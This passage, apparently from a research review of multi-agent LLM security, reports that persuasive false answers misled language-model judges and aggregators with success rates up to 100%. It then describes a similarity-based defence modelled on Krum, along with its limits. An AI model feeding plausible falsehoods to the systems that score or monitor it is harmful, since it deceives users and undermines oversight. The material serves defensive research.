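Even a judge with relevant knowledge can accept a persuasive falsehood. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, found that plausible false responses could mislead systems in which a language model summarised or scored agents' answers, with success rates of up to 100%. They did not test Self-Anchored Consensus, Minority Sentinel or AgentAuditor, but all three rely at least partly on a language model to assess answers or arguments.

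Wang and colleagues' own defence still judges responses by agreement. It converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then selects the response most similar to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, much as Krum does. With two malicious agents among ten, this rule resisted every attack they tried, including attacks designed against it. Its guarantee assumes that honest responses are probably all close in meaning to the correct answer, so it does not protect an honest minority.
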